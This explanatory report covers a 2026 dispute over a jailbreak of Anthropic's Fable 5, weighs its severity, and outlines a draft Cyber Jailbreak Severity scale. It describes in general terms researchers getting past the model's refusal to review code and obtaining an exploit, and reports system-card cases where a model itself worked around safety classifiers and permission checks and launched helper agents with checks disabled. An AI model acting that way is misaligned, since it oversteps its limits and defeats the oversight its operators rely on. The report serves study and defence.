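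Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to tell officials about significant jailbreaks. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The government's new approach also affected OpenAI, which first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at the government's request. An executive order signed in June had set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to show their models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the arrangement.

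### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's report was not public. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code for security problems. The researchers then got results using a method that involved several manual steps and that Moussouris considered ordinary defensive work. On 30 June Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from its first statement.

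The seriousness of a jailbreak depends on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes and how easily the developer can fix it. The public evidence on the seriousness of Amazon's finding is mixed.

| Measure | Reasons to grade it low | Reasons to grade it high |
|---|---|---|
| Added capability | Weaker models produced the same results | The reported flaws were too easy to show the method's limits |
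| Breadth | No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 was known | It worked on several flaws and produced one exploit |
| Effort | It took several manual steps | The requests themselves were simple |
| Ease of repair | A new classifier stopped it within three weeks | The repair also blocks more harmless coding requests |

Anthropic's best evidence suggests that the jailbreak gave users little they could not get from other models. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. CyberScoop also reported that some experts saw no evidence that anyone had used a bypass to reach the dangerous new abilities that worried officials.

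These comparisons show that the results in Amazon's report gave an attacker little that was new. They are weaker evidence about what else the method could have obtained. Finding a flaw that every model can find does not show whether the method would also have led Fable 5 to flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. To find out, testers would have to try the method on flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic wrote that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it published cover only the flaws in the report.

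Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It calls this buffer a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A user can therefore get past the classifiers with a request that falls within the margin and obtain nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. It ranks a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, between a minor jailbreak and a universal one. FAR AI's tests in July also found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

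The exploit does not clearly fall within the safety margin. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what the model should block, and it puts exploit development under "high-risk dual use". The margin mostly covers "low-risk dual use". One demonstration that many weaker models can match poses little danger, but according to Anthropic's list, the classifiers probably should have stopped it.

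The UK AI Security Institute measures the effort a jailbreak takes by counting expert hours. Amazon has not said how many its method took, but Moussouris found it easy, according to Kahn (2026). She still thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. She and other security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Her co-signers had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of how much they valued the models than of how serious the jailbreak was.

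There was least agreement on whether the behaviour could be fixed. Moussouris argued that it "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because defenders need the same ability to repair their own code and check that the repair works. The new classifier did stop the reported method, but the 99% figure applies only to that method, not to adaptive attacks. Anthropic conceded that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In a later article, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

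Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, while letting it find and fix the rest. This distinction is particularly hard to make because two users may send almost identical requests about different programs, and how difficult a flaw is to find may become clear only once the model has found it. Which flaws should be blocked also changes whenever another company releases a better model.

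### A draft scale for grading jailbreaks

Software companies have long graded flaws in their programs on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Chatbot companies had no equivalent, so a developer and a government had no agreed way to decide how urgent a jailbreak was. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for merely informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

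An assessor scores a jailbreak on four measures: capability gain (G), breadth (B), ease of weaponisation (W) and discoverability (D). The rules amount to

initial level = 0 if G = 0; otherwise, the level assigned to the total G + B + W + D

final level ≥ initial level

Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts' work, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower if the attacker needs expertise to pick out the useful parts. Breadth is the number of targets or tasks the method works on, and a method that works on only one flaw scores 0. Ease of weaponisation measures the work needed to turn a known method into an attack, and discoverability measures how easily an attacker could learn the method. A public method gets full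 marks for discoverability, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets 0.

Ease of repair is not one of the four, but an assessor may raise the final level if the developer cannot fix the weakness soon or if the jailbreak exposes a critical new flaw in widely used software. The assessor cannot lower the level below the initial score.

Souly and colleagues had measured how useful a jailbroken reply was, whereas Anthropic's scale measures how much more useful it is than what an attacker could get elsewhere. A jailbreak's grade can therefore change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have received a high score for capability gain. The same jailbreak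 would be graded CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Under these rules, the June dispute depends on the first measure, capability gain. If only the flaws in Amazon's report count, the gain is zero, scoring stops, and the finding is CJS-0 however easy the method was. If the method could also have reached flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, the gain is above zero, and the low effort required makes the grade more severe. The scale would not have settled the dispute in June, but it would have identified the test to run. People could still disagree about which tools to compare the model against, and a developer grading its own model has an interest in that choice.

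Anthropic described the scale as an early draft and asked for criticism. It planned to use the grades to decide how quickly to respond, with immediate countermeasures for the most severe jailbreaks, and was setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. In its later system card for Mythos 5.1, which links to the scale, Anthropic reports rare cases in which the model itself worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. Together with cases in which the model launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, these made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. The scale's four measures grade what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, so they are a poor fit for a model that gets around safeguards without an attacker.

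### Disclosure disputes

Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the developer privately and publish later, after the developer has had time to fix it. Amazon told Anthropic privately, but its finding reached the government within days and led to the shutdown before Anthropic had released a fix. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

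Developers and researchers may also disagree about whether a finding is a jailbreak. Within days of the June launch, a security researcher publicly claimed to have broken through Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass its classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. That resolves the dispute only if the classifiers were right to allow the output, which outsiders can't easily judge when a company deliberately blocks many harmless requests.

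In December another researcher complained that Anthropic had ignored his reports. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, gives his account. In July he and colleagues at the CERT centre of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute had described seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. He says he reported both to Anthropic and that the company marked them "resolved". He says he tried one again a few days before Anthropic's stock-market flotation, and it still worked with the same prompts.

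The article reports one person's claim, but CERT Coordination Center's public notice *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) had already described a jailbreak of the same name that affected several companies' services. If it is the same method, it had been public for about a year and a half when the researcher tried it again.

Such a method would get full marks for discoverability on Anthropic's scale, but the scale covers only cybersecurity. It would not apply to the forbidden answers in the complaint, which concerned drugs, firebombs and uranium enrichment.
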